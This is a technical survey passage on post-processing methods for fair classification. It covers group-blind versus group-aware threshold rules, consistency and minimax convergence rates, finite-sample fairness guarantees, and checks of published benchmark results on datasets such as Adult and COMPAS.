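Unlike a group-aware rule under demographic parity, a group-blind rule can become unfair if an estimate is inaccurate, because the lender calculates the approval gap from estimated group memberships. Let ε_G be the largest value of E|π̂_k/p̂_k − π_k/p_k| over the groups. Xian and Zhao prove that the true disparity is at most δ + ε_G.

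In the city example, suppose the model estimates group 1's share as 0.7 in the north and 0.3 in the south. The lender then calculates a gap of 5 points for the ordinary classifier. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lender changes nothing, and the true gap stays at 7.5 points. The bound allows up to 25 points.

The rule can be fair even if the membership estimates are inexact, as long as the estimated share of each group is correct on average among people with the same score and the same membership estimate. This is a form of multicalibration, and it is stronger than ordinary calibration. A model that gives everyone a membership probability of 0.5 is calibrated, since half of all applicants belong to group 1. But applicants with η above 0.8 all live in the north, so 80% of them belong to group 1, and the gap doesn't show up at all in the model's estimates.

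Recalibrating that model at each value of η gives probabilities of 0.8 above η = 0.8 and 7/15 below it. The lender can now reach exact parity, but with an error of 31.2% rather than 27.2%. Oddly, the resulting rule approves applicants with η between 0.45 and 0.80 and those above 0.91, and refuses those in between. Multicalibration guarantees fairness, but accuracy still depends on how well the membership estimate distinguishes the groups.

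In tests on real data, calibrating the models often improved fairness, accuracy or both, though not consistently.

### Is the group-blind rule consistent?

Chzhen and colleagues left this question open, and the later result of Khurana and colleagues covers only a fixed trade-off weight. For a fixed tolerance, the sensitivity bounds of Xian and Zhao supply most of the answer. Adding the loss from the score to the loss from the membership estimate gives

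error ≤ fair optimum + 2ε + 2ε_G/(δ + ε_G)

where ε is the L1 error of the score. If both estimates converge and δ is positive, the two extra terms go to 0. The bounds also cover equal opportunity, with "in group k and label 1" in place of group membership.

At a tolerance of 0 the last term equals 2 for any positive ε_G, so the bound is uninformative. Xian and Zhao show that the dependence on 1/δ is unavoidable in general. To see why, suppose both neighbourhoods are half group 1, everyone in the north has η = 0.9 and everyone in the south has η = 0.1. Approving only the north is exactly fair and has an error of 10%. Now suppose the membership model is off by 0.001, giving 0.501 in the north and 0.499 in the south. The lender calculates a gap of 0.002 for this rule and rejects it. Only rules that approve both neighbourhoods at the same rate have a calculated gap of 0, and they all have an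 error of 50%. More data reduces the membership error but rarely makes it exactly 0, so the lender's error stays at 50%.

Group-aware rules avoid this problem because their multipliers are bounded. Under demographic parity, t never has to exceed the population share of the group that starts ahead, because that group's threshold reaches 1 there. A group-blind rule can need a very large multiplier if the weight w(x) is tiny for everyone. In the example, with a tolerance of 0.001, the lender calculates a multiplier of 200.

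A lender who wants exact parity in the limit can use a tolerance that shrinks more slowly than the membership error. With δ = √ε_G, the disparity is at most √ε_G + ε_G. The error exceeds that of the best exactly fair rule by at most 2ε + 2√ε_G, because allowing a positive tolerance can only lower the minimum error. Both bounds go to 0 as ε and ε_G do.

The lender also has to estimate the weights from a finite sample. With m classes, K groups and N unlabelled records, Xian and Zhao show that with probability at least 1 − α the disparity exceeds δ by at most a constant times

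(1/p_min) · √((m·K·ln m + ln(K/α))/N)

where p_min is the share of the smallest group. The excess risk has a similar term and another of order √(ln(K/α)/N)/(δ·p_min), so here too the tolerance must not shrink too fast. For many classes the bound is very loose. Under equalised odds, the biography data have 56 combinations of gender and occupation and about 55,000 records for post-processing. The smallest combination contains at most 1/56 of the people, so the expression is at least 17, and a disparity can't exceed 1. LinearPost nevertheless gave the best trade-offs in most of Xian and Zhao's tests.

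### Bias scores

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, reach the same two-class rule by asking which decisions of the ordinary Bayes classifier to flip. They give each person a bias score:

s(x) = (reduction in the gap from flipping the decision) / (extra error from flipping it)

Under demographic parity, if group 1 has the higher approval rate before any flips, the score's numerator is w(x) for an approved person and −w(x) for a refused one. Its denominator is |2η(x) − 1|. The best rule flips every decision whose score exceeds a cutoff. In the city example, a northern applicant with η(x) = 0.54 and a southern applicant with η(x) = 0.46 both score 1.2/0.08 = 15. The cutoff for exact parity is 10.8, so the lender refuses the first and approves the second. A northern applicant with η(x) = 0.60 scores 6 and stays approved.

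The fitting procedure is the main difference from LinearPost. Chen and colleagues use validation records that contain the true label and group. They try each observed score as the cutoff and keep the most accurate rule whose measured gap is within the tolerance. Because the lender measures disparity with real group membership, a poor membership model can make the rule inaccurate but not, apart from sampling error, unfair. With the model that estimated 0.7 and 0.3, every bias score shrinks by a third, but the ranking stays the same, so the search still finds the best rule. LinearPost with the same model left the gap at 7.5 points. However, the lender needs group membership records for the validation sample, which LinearPost doesn't require at that stage.

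Equalised odds gives each person two bias scores, s₀ for the false positive gap and s₁ for the true positive gap. The best rule flips a decision if

z₀·s₀ + z₁·s₁ > 1

for some numbers z₀ and z₁. The lender can search for the line by trying lines through pairs of data points. Tightening the tolerance can reverse earlier flips. In a simulation, some decisions that the rule flipped at a tolerance of 0.15 went back to their original values at 0.01, so no single score ranks people by how unfair their decisions are.

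The theorem assumes that the scores have a joint continuous distribution. That assumption fails for equalised odds when the features reveal the group, because the two scores of everyone in a group then lie on one line. For a group with shares q of people with label 1 and r with label 0, the line is q·s₁ − r·s₀ = 1, or the same equation with the signs reversed. If the best cutoff coincides with this line, everyone in the group ties and the rule has to randomise. The same failure occurred in the Neyman–Pearson derivation for small tolerances.

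### Several sensitive features

Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, distinguish two ways to apply a fairness rule when people belong to more than one kind of group. Independent fairness applies the rule to each feature separately, for example to gender and then to race. Intersectional fairness applies it to every combination of the features' values.

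Independent fairness can hide large differences between subgroups. Suppose gender and race define four equally large subgroups, and the lender approves 60% of white women, 40% of white men, 40% of black women and 60% of black men. Women, men, black applicants and white applicants all have an approval rate of 50%, but the subgroup rates differ by 20 percentage points. If every subgroup's rate is close to the overall rate, however, the rate for each gender and race must be too, because it is an average of subgroup rates.

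Under demographic parity with M subgroups, the threshold of Yang and colleagues simplifies to

T(x) = 1/2 + Σ_m λ_m · (π_m(x)/p_m − 1)

with one multiplier λ_m per subgroup. A person's threshold rises if she probably belongs to subgroups with positive multipliers. Equalised odds needs two sets of multipliers. The number of subgroups is a product, so two genders, five races and four age bands make 40 subgroups, whereas independent fairness would involve only 11 groups. Yang and colleagues also derive the rule for accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates, and for limits on the ratio between a subgroup's rate and the overall rate. Both fit the same framework because they are linear in the decisions.

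Much of the consistency argument still applies. Error and disparity are linear in the rule, approving everyone with the same probability meets the constraints, and strong duality holds. The dual function is jointly concave in the multipliers, so if there are no ties, every constraint holds at its maximum.

Bisection no longer works with several multipliers, because changing one affects every group's rate. Yang and colleagues choose the multipliers by grid search between −1 and 1. The four subgroups above have three free multipliers, since one is redundant, so a grid with 21 values per multiplier has 9,261 points. Forty subgroups have 39 free multipliers, which is too many for grid search. The practical alternative is to solve the dual problem, as LinearPost does. The sampling bound also has to grow with the number of estimates, because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers cutoffs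 on a single score, and the rule is now a linear function of several estimates.

Ties also need more care than they get in the theorem. Yang and colleagues allow any approval probability for tied people, but exact parity can require a specific one, such as 7/15 in the lender's population of 200. With several subgroups, each may need a different probability.

### Many classes without a no-atom assumption

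*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* presents a method called OptFair. Its version of the optimal rule gives each class a value, which under demographic parity is

β_y(x) = P(Y = y | X = x) + Σ_a λ_{y,a} · (1 − π_a(x)/p_a)

The rule picks the class with the highest value. If several classes tie, it randomises among them, so the theorem needs no assumption about atoms. But the theorem doesn't give the randomisation probabilities, which depend on the whole population.

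OptFair avoids this by adding an entropic regulariser. Entropy measures how evenly a rule spreads its probability across the classes, and the method minimises the error minus τ times the average entropy, subject to the fairness constraints. The solution is a softmax:

P(Ŷ = y | X = x) = exp(β_y(x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(β_j(x)/τ)

The applicant's values for repaying on time, repaying late and defaulting are 0.42, 0.43 and 0.15. With τ = 0.01, the rule predicts "late" with probability 73% and "on time" with probability 27%. With two classes, the rule reduces to the logistic curve that Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan use.

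The multipliers minimise the dual function

E[τ · ln Σ_j exp(β_j(X)/τ)] + δ · Σ|λ|

The first term is smooth and convex, and its slope in each multiplier is minus the corresponding disparity. At the minimum, the slope of the whole function is 0, so every disparity lies between −δ and δ. OptFair finds the minimum on data by proximal gradient descent, which takes gradient steps on the first term and then shrinks the multipliers to account for the second.

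The error bound separates three sources of error:

| Source | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Score error | L1 error of the class probabilities and of the model that predicts the group from features and label | Better models |
| Finite-sample error | √(ln(1/α)/N), from fitting the multipliers on N records | More records |
| Group-frequency error | Errors in the estimated shares of groups and labels that appear in the constraints | More records from rare groups |

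The third source can dominate under equal opportunity. If a group makes up 1% of 10,000 records and 40% of its members have label 1, about 40 records are in the group and have label 1. The lender's estimate of their share of all records then has a typical relative error of 16%.

The fitted rule's error exceeds that of the regularised optimum by at most τ·ln m plus a constant times (1 + 1/τ)·ε_total, where ε_total is the sum of the three errors. The regularised optimum is at most τ·ln m worse than the true fair optimum, because entropy never exceeds ln m. This proof of consistency therefore needs τ to go to 0 more slowly than ε_total. Setting τ near √ε_total balances the terms, so a total error of 0.01 gives a bound of order 0.1 on the excess error. The 1/τ factor is probably due in part to the method of proof. With two classes, the softmax is an increasing function of a linear score, so the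 sampling bound for thresholds on that score holds at any τ, as it did for the ramp.

The constants also grow with B, OptFair's limit on the total size of the multipliers. B may have to be as large as 1/δ to allow the optimal multipliers. A constant rule has no disparity, so its Lagrangian at those multipliers is its error minus δ·Σ|λ|. This can't be below the fair optimum, so Σ|λ| ≤ 1/δ. The guarantee therefore weakens as the tolerance δ approaches 0, as LinearPost's does.

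### Data held by several parties

In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, train a model together without sharing their records. *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the multi-class approach to this setting. It limits both the disparity over all clients combined (global fairness) and the disparity within each client (local fairness).

Local and global fairness do not imply each other. Suppose one of two equally large hospitals admits 80% of its patients to a programme and the other admits 40%, regardless of group. Both hospitals are locally fair, but if 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 0 attend the first hospital, the overall admission rates are 70% for group 1 and 50% for group 0.

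In the optimal solution of Zhang and colleagues, each client has its own classifier, which uses the client's own class and membership probabilities, one set of multipliers shared by all clients for global fairness, and another set for that client's local constraints. A small client, such as a small hospital, therefore has to estimate its local multipliers from few patients.

Zhang and colleagues express each client's optimal classifier as a random mixture of deterministic ones. If ties between classes have probability 0, a client can replace the mixture with one deterministic rule without losing fairness or accuracy. This requires the scores within every client to have no atoms, which is harder to satisfy than the same assumption on the pooled scores, because an atom at a single client, such as one hospital, can be enough to break that client's local constraint.

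## How fast the guarantees take hold

A consistent post-processor can converge arbitrarily slowly. Suppose applicants' features fall into a million equally common cells, and η is 0.9 in half the cells and 0.1 in the other half, with no pattern. Ten thousand records leave about 99% of the cells empty. The lender can only guess in an empty cell, so its error is close to 50%, compared with a Bayes error of 10%. A consistent method reaches 10% once the cells contain enough records, but with a trillion cells it would need about a million times as much data. No method has a convergence rate that holds for every population, so theorems about rates have to restrict the population.

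### The assumptions behind a rate

In their work on bounded demographic disparity, Zeng and colleagues assume three things about the population.

The first is that η is smooth in the features within each group, with smoothness β. If β = 1, η changes at most in proportion to the change in the features. A larger β means that η has more derivatives, so a polynomial fits it well over a wider neighbourhood.

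They also assume that each group's features have a density between two positive constants wherever members of the group occur, so none of those regions is nearly empty of records.

These two conditions determine how accurately one can estimate η from the data. With β = 1, the lender can estimate an applicant's η by averaging the labels of people in her group whose features are within a distance h of hers. Their η differs from hers by order h. With d features, about nh^d records lie that close, so the noise in the average is of order 1/√(nh^d). The two errors balance when h = n^(−1/(2+d)). With two features and 10,000 records spread over a unit square, h is 0.1 and the average uses about 100 people. For general β, the best achievable error in estimating η is of order n^(−β/(2β+d)).

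The third assumption, a margin condition, is that the share of people whose η is within ε of their group's threshold is at most a constant times ε^γ. A larger γ means fewer people near the threshold. In the worked example, where η is uniform on [0, 1] in group 1 and on [0, 0.8] in group 0, γ is 1.

A small error in the score changes decisions only for people near the threshold, where a wrong decision adds little to the risk, and the margin condition limits how many such people there are. Suppose every score in the worked example is within 0.02 of η and the thresholds are right. Then at most 4% of group 1 and 5% of group 0 can get the wrong decision. Each wrong decision adds at most 0.04 to the fairness-aware excess risk, the version that measures distance from the fair thresholds and is never negative, so the total is at most 0.18 percentage points. Without counting how many people are near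 the thresholds, the bound would be 4 points. In general, an error of ε in the scores and thresholds leads to an excess risk of order ε^(1+γ).

The thresholds in the condition are those of the fair Bayes classifier, not 1/2. If nobody has η between 0.45 and 0.55, scores within 0.04 of η reproduce the ordinary Bayes classifier exactly. But if half of group 0 has η between 0.39 and 0.41, and the fairness rule sets that group's threshold at 0.40, the same scores can put that half on the wrong side of the threshold.

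### The best possible rate under demographic parity

Zeng and colleagues ask how well any method can do on the worst population that meets these conditions. This is the minimax excess risk. When the fairness rule binds and the approval gap changes continuously with the thresholds, they prove that the expected fairness-aware excess risk is at least a constant times

n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ))

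The first term is the error in the score, raised to the power 1 + γ. Ordinary classification has the same term.

The second term comes from the thresholds. The lender measures the approval gap with a sampling error of order 1/√n. If moving the multiplier t by ε changes the gap by about ε^γ, this becomes an error of n^(−1/(2γ)) in t, which is then also raised to the power 1 + γ. When few people are near the thresholds, the gap hardly responds to t, so the right thresholds are hard to estimate. The margin condition therefore also needs a lower limit on how many people are near the thresholds, to rule out an even flatter gap. The paper prints the exponent of this lower limit as 1/γ, which must be a slip for γ. With γ above 1, no population could satisfy both printed limits, and the stated rate follows only from the exponent γ.

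To prove the second term, Zeng and colleagues construct two populations that have different best thresholds but that no method can reliably distinguish using n records, so every method will be wrong on at least one of them.

The threshold term is larger than the score term only if γ exceeds 1 + d/(2β). Since the theorem also assumes that γβ is at most d, this requires more than 2β features. With β = 1, d = 4 and γ = 4, the score term is n^(−5/6) and the threshold term is n^(−5/8), so fairness slows the rate, which never happens when γ = 1. The threshold term disappears if the ordinary Bayes classifier already meets the tolerance, or if the threshold falls on an atom, where the gap has a jump that is easy to locate.

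Their method FairBayes-DDP+ achieves this rate, so nobody can improve on it by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions.

The next table compares the rate at two sample sizes, with γ = 1 and the unknown constants left out, so only the ratio between the two rates is meaningful.

| Features and smoothness | Rate | 10,000 records | 1,000,000 records | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
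| d = 2, β = 1 | n^(−1/2) | 0.010 | 0.001 | 4 times |
| d = 10, β = 3 | n^(−3/8) | 0.032 | 0.006 | 6 times |
| d = 10, β = 1 | n^(−1/6) | 0.215 | 0.100 | 64 times |

A hundred times as much data cuts the excess risk by a factor of ten with two features, but by a factor of only about two with ten features and β = 1. The exponent in the last row also appeared in the bound for unconstrained optimisation, where a better proof removed it, but no better method or proof can remove it here.

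Zeng and colleagues simulated the first case at zero tolerance. The fairness-aware excess risk fell by a factor of about 20, from 0.041 with 100 records to 0.002 with 12,800. Under the worst-case rate it would fall by a factor of 11, but it can fall faster for populations that are not the worst case.

The ordinary error can converge more slowly than the fairness-aware excess risk because it also includes t times the difference between the rule's disparity and the tolerance. That difference is typically of order 1/√n, however large γ is.

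### Offsets for people on the threshold

The rate also holds if many people have η exactly at a threshold, but the method then needs an extra step. In the lender's population of 200, 75 people in group 0 are exactly on the threshold under exact parity, but their estimated scores scatter around it. A plain cutoff approves those whose estimates are above the threshold, which might be half of them or a tenth, and more data doesn't bring that share to the required 7/15.

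FairBayes-DDP+ treats everyone whose score is within a small offset ℓ of the threshold as tied. The idea comes from Rigollet and Vert's work in 2009 on estimating where a density exceeds a given level. In the lender's population, 60% of group 1 and 25% of group 0 score clearly above their thresholds, and 75% of group 0 is in the band. The method computes

(0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 7/15

and approves people in the band with that probability.

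The offset ℓ must shrink as the sample grows but stay larger than the typical error in the score, or some of the tied people will fall outside the band. An offset of the same order as that error, n^(−β/(2β+d)), meets both requirements if its constant is large enough. It doesn't slow the rate, because a wrong decision about someone within ℓ of the threshold adds at most an amount of order ℓ to the excess risk.

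The method must also find t when the gap jumps. It computes three values of t, at which the gap on the sample first drops below the tolerance plus a small amount, the tolerance, and the tolerance minus the same amount. If two neighbouring values nearly coincide, the gap has jumped, and the method places t at the jump. In the lender's population, all three values are close to 0.1.

Zeng and colleagues prove that the resulting disparity exceeds the tolerance by at most order 1/√n with high probability. The explicit inequality in their theorem is weaker, since it covers only excesses larger than order ℓ^γ, which is n^(−1/4) in the simulation. The simulated disparity fell from 0.066 to 0.010 as the sample grew 128-fold, a factor of about 7. A rate of n^(−1/2) would give a factor of about 11, and n^(−1/4) a factor of about 3. Larger offsets reduced the disparity faster and the excess risk more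 slowly.

### Fairness that doesn't depend on the score

If a guarantee holds only up to a term of order 1/√n, the disparity can exceed the tolerance δ on any particular sample. Hou and Zhang instead require their rule to keep the disparity at or below δ with probability at least 1 − α, for any population and at the sample size the lender has.

Their method is a threshold search with a buffer. It takes any estimates of η and of the group weights, then moves t away from 0 only until the disparity on a separate calibration sample is at most δ − b. The buffer b is large enough to cover the sampling error for every possible t at once. Under equal opportunity, if n_a is the number of calibration records from group a with label 1, the buffer is

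b = Σ_a [72·√(2 ln(4e²)/n_a) + √(ln(4/α)/(2n_a))]

The buffer depends only on the sample sizes and α. The calibration records include labels and groups, so the lender can count how many of the people who repaid would have been approved. Chzhen and colleagues rely on the scores instead.

The guarantee requires that the estimates produce no ties, which a small perturbation can usually ensure, and that the tolerance be at least 2b. For group-blind rules, the tolerance must exceed 2b by an amount that depends on how often the estimated weight has the wrong sign, so the guarantee still depends on the quality of the group prediction.

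With the printed constants, the lender would need about 57 million people with label 1 in each group to meet the second condition at a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Hou and Zhang did not try to find the smallest buffer. In their experiments, they replaced it with a much smaller one, √(ln(1/α)/n₁), where n₁ is the total number of calibration records with label 1. The theorem doesn't cover this smaller buffer.

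Group-aware rules have a valid buffer that is nearly as practical. Each group's rule is a single cutoff on the score, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality from the plug-in proof applies, and the second term of b alone is enough. The lender then needs about 3,500 people with label 1 in each group instead of 57 million.

In one simulation with 1,000 calibration records and a tolerance of 0.08, Hou and Zhang's group-aware rule with the buffer had a disparity of at most 0.078 in 95 of 100 runs. A plug-in rule from Zeng and colleagues, which estimates disparity through the score, had an average disparity of 0.112 and exceeded 0.25 in about one run in twenty. The buffer raised the error from 17.9% to 18.3%, compared with a best possible error of 16.1%.

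Such guarantees are easier to obtain under demographic parity, because the lender can measure disparity without any labels. *Set to Be Fair* (2025) proves that, for classifiers that output a set of possible labels instead of a single one, the sets' average size and disparity stay within order 1/√N of their targets for any population. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) proves that the fairness violation of its post-processed numerical predictions depends only on the unlabelled sample, whatever model produced the original predictions.

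### What the score still determines

Although the score can't make Hou and Zhang's group-aware rule unfair, it can make the rule inaccurate. Let ε_η be the largest error in the score over all applicants and ε_w the largest error in the weight w. With high probability, the ordinary excess risk is at most a constant times

t·b + ε_η^(1+γ) + (t·ε_w)^(1+γ)

The first term comes from the buffer, which leaves about b of the tolerance unused, and each unused unit adds t. The other two terms come from estimation errors, which the margin condition raises to the power 1 + γ.

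The bound needs more assumptions than the fairness guarantee. Besides the margin condition, the disparity has to change at a fairly regular rate as t moves, and the disparity of the ordinary Bayes classifier must not be too close to the tolerance on either side.

Hou and Zhang measure ordinary excess risk among fair rules because they think the fairness-aware version can underestimate how hard the problem is. The fairness-aware version leaves out the risk that the buffer adds, which is of order t/√n.

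For group-aware rules, t is at most 1 under equal opportunity, so the t/√n term is at most of order 1/√n. If 2βγ is at most d, the error in the score is at least as large as this term, and Hou and Zhang's bound matches the lower bound for any method, up to logarithmic factors. For larger γ, they conjecture that the t/√n term is unavoidable but haven't proved it.

### The price of group-blindness

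A group-blind rule requires the lender to estimate how likely each applicant is to belong to each group. This adds a source of error, and t can be as large as 1/δ, which magnifies that error. Xian and Zhao had shown that their own method can't avoid the dependence on 1/δ, and Hou and Zhang prove that no method can.

Their proof uses two populations that N records can't reliably distinguish. Every group-blind rule has a slightly smaller disparity in the second population, about 1 − c/(δ√N) times its disparity in the first, where c is a constant. Since the lender can't tell which population it faces, its rule has to be fair in the first, which leaves about c/√N of the tolerance unused in the second. Each unit of unused tolerance can add up to 1/δ to the error, so the added error is of order 1/(δ√N).

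Suppose there are two features, β = 1 for both η and the group probabilities, γ = 1, and the tolerance δ is 0.05. Leaving out constants, the group-aware rate is 1/√N. For the worst group-blind population, the largest term is 1/(δ²√N), or 400/√N, so a group-blind lender would need 160,000 times as many records to reach the same excess risk. If the tolerance is below order N^(−1/4), which is 0.1 at 10,000 records and about 0.03 at a million, the worst-case group-blind excess risk cannot fall below a constant.

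These figures apply to populations whose features reveal very little about group membership. In the city example, where 80% of the north belongs to group 1, exact parity needs a multiplier of only 0.09, so errors in the group estimates hardly matter.

The lower limit rises as the tolerance tightens, even though a stricter tolerance leaves fewer rules to choose from. Hou and Zhang explain that a larger multiplier gives the group weight more influence on the decision boundary. The boundary can then be more irregular, and so harder to estimate.

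### When each applicant is a curve

The rate n^(−β/(2β+d)) is useless if the features are whole curves, such as heart tracings, because d is then infinite. Hu and colleagues get a rate by assuming that, within each group, the curves follow a Gaussian process (a normal distribution over functions) whose average depends on the label but whose covariance does not. The ratio of the two labels' densities then has an explicit formula, a sum over the main patterns in which the curves vary.

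Two numbers determine the rate. The variance of the j-th pattern shrinks like j^(−u), and the difference between the labels' average curves along that pattern is at most of order j^(−v). The method estimates the first J patterns and ignores the rest. Under equal opportunity, the fairness-aware excess risk is of order

N^(−(2v−u−1)/(2u+2)) if v < (3u+2)/2, and N^(−(2v−u−1)/(2v−u)) otherwise

up to logarithmic factors. With u = 2 and v = 3, this is N^(−1/2). With v = 5, the difference between the labels is concentrated in fewer patterns and the rate improves to N^(−7/8). The ordinary error has an additional term of order t/√N from the sampling error in the disparity, so when the fairness rule binds, it does not benefit from the improvement.

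The theorem also requires the disparity to change with t near the optimal multiplier, as in Zeng and colleagues' margin condition. Hu and colleagues also call the exponent γ, but their convention is reversed, so a larger γ means a steeper change.

Finally, the disparity of the ordinary Bayes classifier must not be just inside the tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.10 and the estimation error in the disparity is 0.03, the theorem excludes populations where this disparity is between 0.07 and 0.10. The best rule for such a population needs no correction, but the disparity on the sample may be 0.11, and the method then moves the thresholds anyway. The excluded range narrows as the sample grows, so any given population eventually falls outside it unless the classifier's disparity equals the tolerance exactly.

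The condition affects only the rate. The duality argument for plug-in rules doesn't use it, so a method with a consistent score is still consistent inside the excluded range, and its excess risk is at most of the order of the score's L1 error plus 1/√N.

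## Checking a consistency claim on data

A proof can have a gap, and code can differ from the method the proof describes. A simulation can expose both problems because the experimenter chooses the population and therefore knows η, the fair Bayes classifier, and that classifier's error, all of which are unknown for real data.

### Simulating a population with known η

The worked example makes a convenient test population. Draw the group by a fair coin, draw a feature x uniformly from [0, 1], and set the label to 1 with probability x in group 1 and 0.8x in group 0. Under exact demographic parity, the error of a consistent method settles at 0.2722 and its disparity at 0. The test then has four steps:

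1. Choose sample sizes that grow by a factor of four, such as 400, 1,600, 6,400 and 25,600. Let the training sample and the threshold sample grow together.
2. At each size, draw at least 100 new datasets and run the whole method on each, including any tuning.
3. Calculate the error and disparity of each fitted rule from η, not from simulated labels.
4. Plot error and disparity separately, each against its limit. Then plot the distances from the limits on logarithmic axes, where a rate such as 1/√N appears as a straight line and a failure to converge as a flat one.

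The third step matters because the Bayes error and the fair optimum are only 0.35 percentage points apart here. Counting mistakes on simulated labels would require about 1.6 million test people to get a standard error a tenth of that gap. Averaging 1 − η over approved people and η over refused people requires about a tenth as many. Averaging (f − f*)(1 − 2η) is better still, because the term is 0 for everyone whom the fitted rule f and the fair Bayes classifier f* treat alike.

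With perfect scores, the average disparity should be about 0.8/√N for N people in the threshold sample, which is 0.04 at 400 people and 0.01 at 6,400. A method can pass this test even if its error stays above the optimum. For example, a method that receives only hard labels reaches a disparity of 0, but its error settles at 0.3000.

If the error falls to 0.2722 in a second run, with η itself in place of the trained score, the post-processor works and the problem lies in the score. This run also distinguishes slow convergence from none, since with many features the score's error can fall so slowly that its curve looks flat at any feasible sample size. A third run should use a population with atoms, such as the lender's 200 applicants, where a deterministic cutoff never reaches parity.

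Zeng and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind for FairBayes in 2022. They drew ten features from normal distributions that depended on group and label, fitted logistic regressions to 20,000 records, and tested on 5,000, repeating the process 100 times. Under demographic parity with tolerances of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, FairBayes reached accuracies of 73.5%, 75.5%, 77.0% and 78.1%, compared with best possible accuracies of 73.5%, 75.5%, 77.2% and 78.2%. At a tolerance of 0, the measured disparity averaged 0.013. A perfectly fair rule would average about 0.012 on a test set of that size, so the experiment can't detect a remaining disparity much smaller than that.

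Their figures for equal opportunity show that the benchmark needs checking. The best possible accuracy is listed as 78.1% at tolerances of 0 and 0.04, and 78.7% at 0.08 and 0.12. But the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the tolerance, so each further 0.04 of tolerance can't raise the best accuracy by more than the previous 0.04 did. At least one of these theoretical values must be off by a tenth of a point or more.

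The simulation used one sample size and a model family that contains the true η. It therefore shows that FairBayes is close to optimal at 20,000 records when the model is correctly specified, but not that it converges in general. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues ran a similar test of pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing methods, using 10,000 training records and four fairness criteria. All three types of method stayed close to the best possible trade-off.

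### Diagnosing real scores

On real data nobody can measure the L1 error of the score, but several checks can reveal a bad one.

**Reliability by group.** The lender can sort one group's held-out records into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of people who have label 1. With 100 people in a bin, that share has a standard error of up to 0.05, so a small group supports only a few bins. A score can pass this check and still contain little information, for example if it gives everyone the group's base rate. The lender should therefore also compare the score's log loss on fresh data with that of other models. If another model has a clearly lower log loss, the first score isn't η. If none does, the score could still differ from η.

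**Ties near the thresholds.** Moving a deterministic cutoff past a score changes a group's approval rate by the share of the group with that score. A k-nearest-neighbours model with k = 10 produces only 11 scores. On Adult, a set of 48,842 US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic found that a deterministic method left a gap of 0.08 with such a model, while their randomised method left 0.02. Ties in η are harder to see because estimated scores scatter around the tied value. One sign is an approval rate that changes a lot when the threshold moves by no more than the likely error in the score.

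**The size of the smallest group.** To know a group's approval rate within m at every cutoff, with 95% confidence, the lender needs about 1.84/m² people from that group in the threshold sample. That is about 740 people for a margin of 0.05 and 4,600 for 0.02. For equal opportunity measured with labels, the lender needs the same number of people with label 1 from that group.

To check whether the second stage needs fresh data, the lender can compare the disparity on the records that set the thresholds with the disparity on records that neither stage used. If the disparity is larger on the unused records by more than sampling error, the model has probably overfitted. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic split the data left over from training into three equal parts to fit, tune and test the post-processor.

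### Results on benchmark datasets

Chzhen and colleagues tested their plug-in rule on five datasets covering income, reoffending, credit, drug use and heart arrhythmia. They used a fixed test set for Adult and averaged over 30 random splits for the others. The random forest was the most accurate base model on every dataset. The table gives accuracy followed by the gap in true positive rates:

| Dataset | Random forest | With the plug-in rule | With the method of Hardt and colleagues |
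|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.86, 0.12 | 0.85, 0.03 | 0.83, 0.05 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.77, 0.11 | 0.76, 0.04 | 0.76, 0.07 |
| German (credit) | 0.78, 0.09 | 0.77, 0.02 | 0.76, 0.06 |
| Drug | 0.86, 0.29 | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.82, 0.09 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.83, 0.09 | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.79, 0.07 |

The experiment differs from the theorem in two ways. It used the same records for both stages, and it tuned the models partly for fairness, choosing the setting with the smallest disparity among those with more than 90% of the best accuracy.

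In a second experiment, Chzhen and colleagues tested the role of unlabelled data by training the forest on a tenth of the records and increasing the unlabelled sample from nothing to eight tenths. On COMPAS, the gap fell from 0.07 to 0.05 and accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.71. On Adult, the gap fell from 0.06 to 0.04 and accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.80. Nothing changed until the unlabelled sample reached four tenths. If sampling error in the thresholds were the only source of disparity, increasing the unlabelled sample from one tenth to eight tenths should have cut the gap by a factor of almost three. The remaining disparity probably comes from the score, which was trained on the same amount of labelled data throughout, and from noise in the test set.

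The experiment in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* is much weaker evidence. Enforcing demographic parity between men and women on Adult raised the test error from 34.1% to 35.0%, which the paper presents as a slight increase. But only about 24% of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000, so predicting a low income for everyone has an error of about 24% and no disparity. The lowest error achievable under demographic parity is therefore at most about 24%, and the method's error is at least about 11 points higher.

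The original classifier was also far worse than that constant prediction, so the fault is probably in the experiment, not the correction. The paper used a random forest of depth 10, and a year later the same kind of model had an error of 14.3% on Adult. It also reports that women made up 47% of the forest's positive predictions, although high earners in Adult are mostly men. The labels or predictions may have been misaligned. A constant prediction satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, so it is an easy check on any result under these criteria.

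The 2021 results of Alabdulmohsin and Lucic pass that check. They compared their Randomized Threshold Optimizer with the method of Hardt and colleagues, adapted to demographic parity, and with an in-processing method that retrains the model repeatedly. The table gives accuracy on Adult, with the approval gap in brackets:

| Model | Uncorrected | Randomized Threshold Optimizer | Hardt and colleagues | Repeated retraining |
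|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 85.7% (0.38) | 84.4% (0.01) | 81.0% (0.01) | 83.9% (0.01) |
| k-nearest neighbours | 86.8% (0.24) | 81.3% (0.02) | 78.7% (0.01) | 80.2% (0.01) |
| Neural network | 85.5% (0.29) | 83.5% (0.01) | 79.7% (0.02) | 83.5% (0.01) |
| Logistic regression | 84.9% (0.39) | 83.0% (0.01) | 79.4% (0.02) | 83.3% (0.01) |

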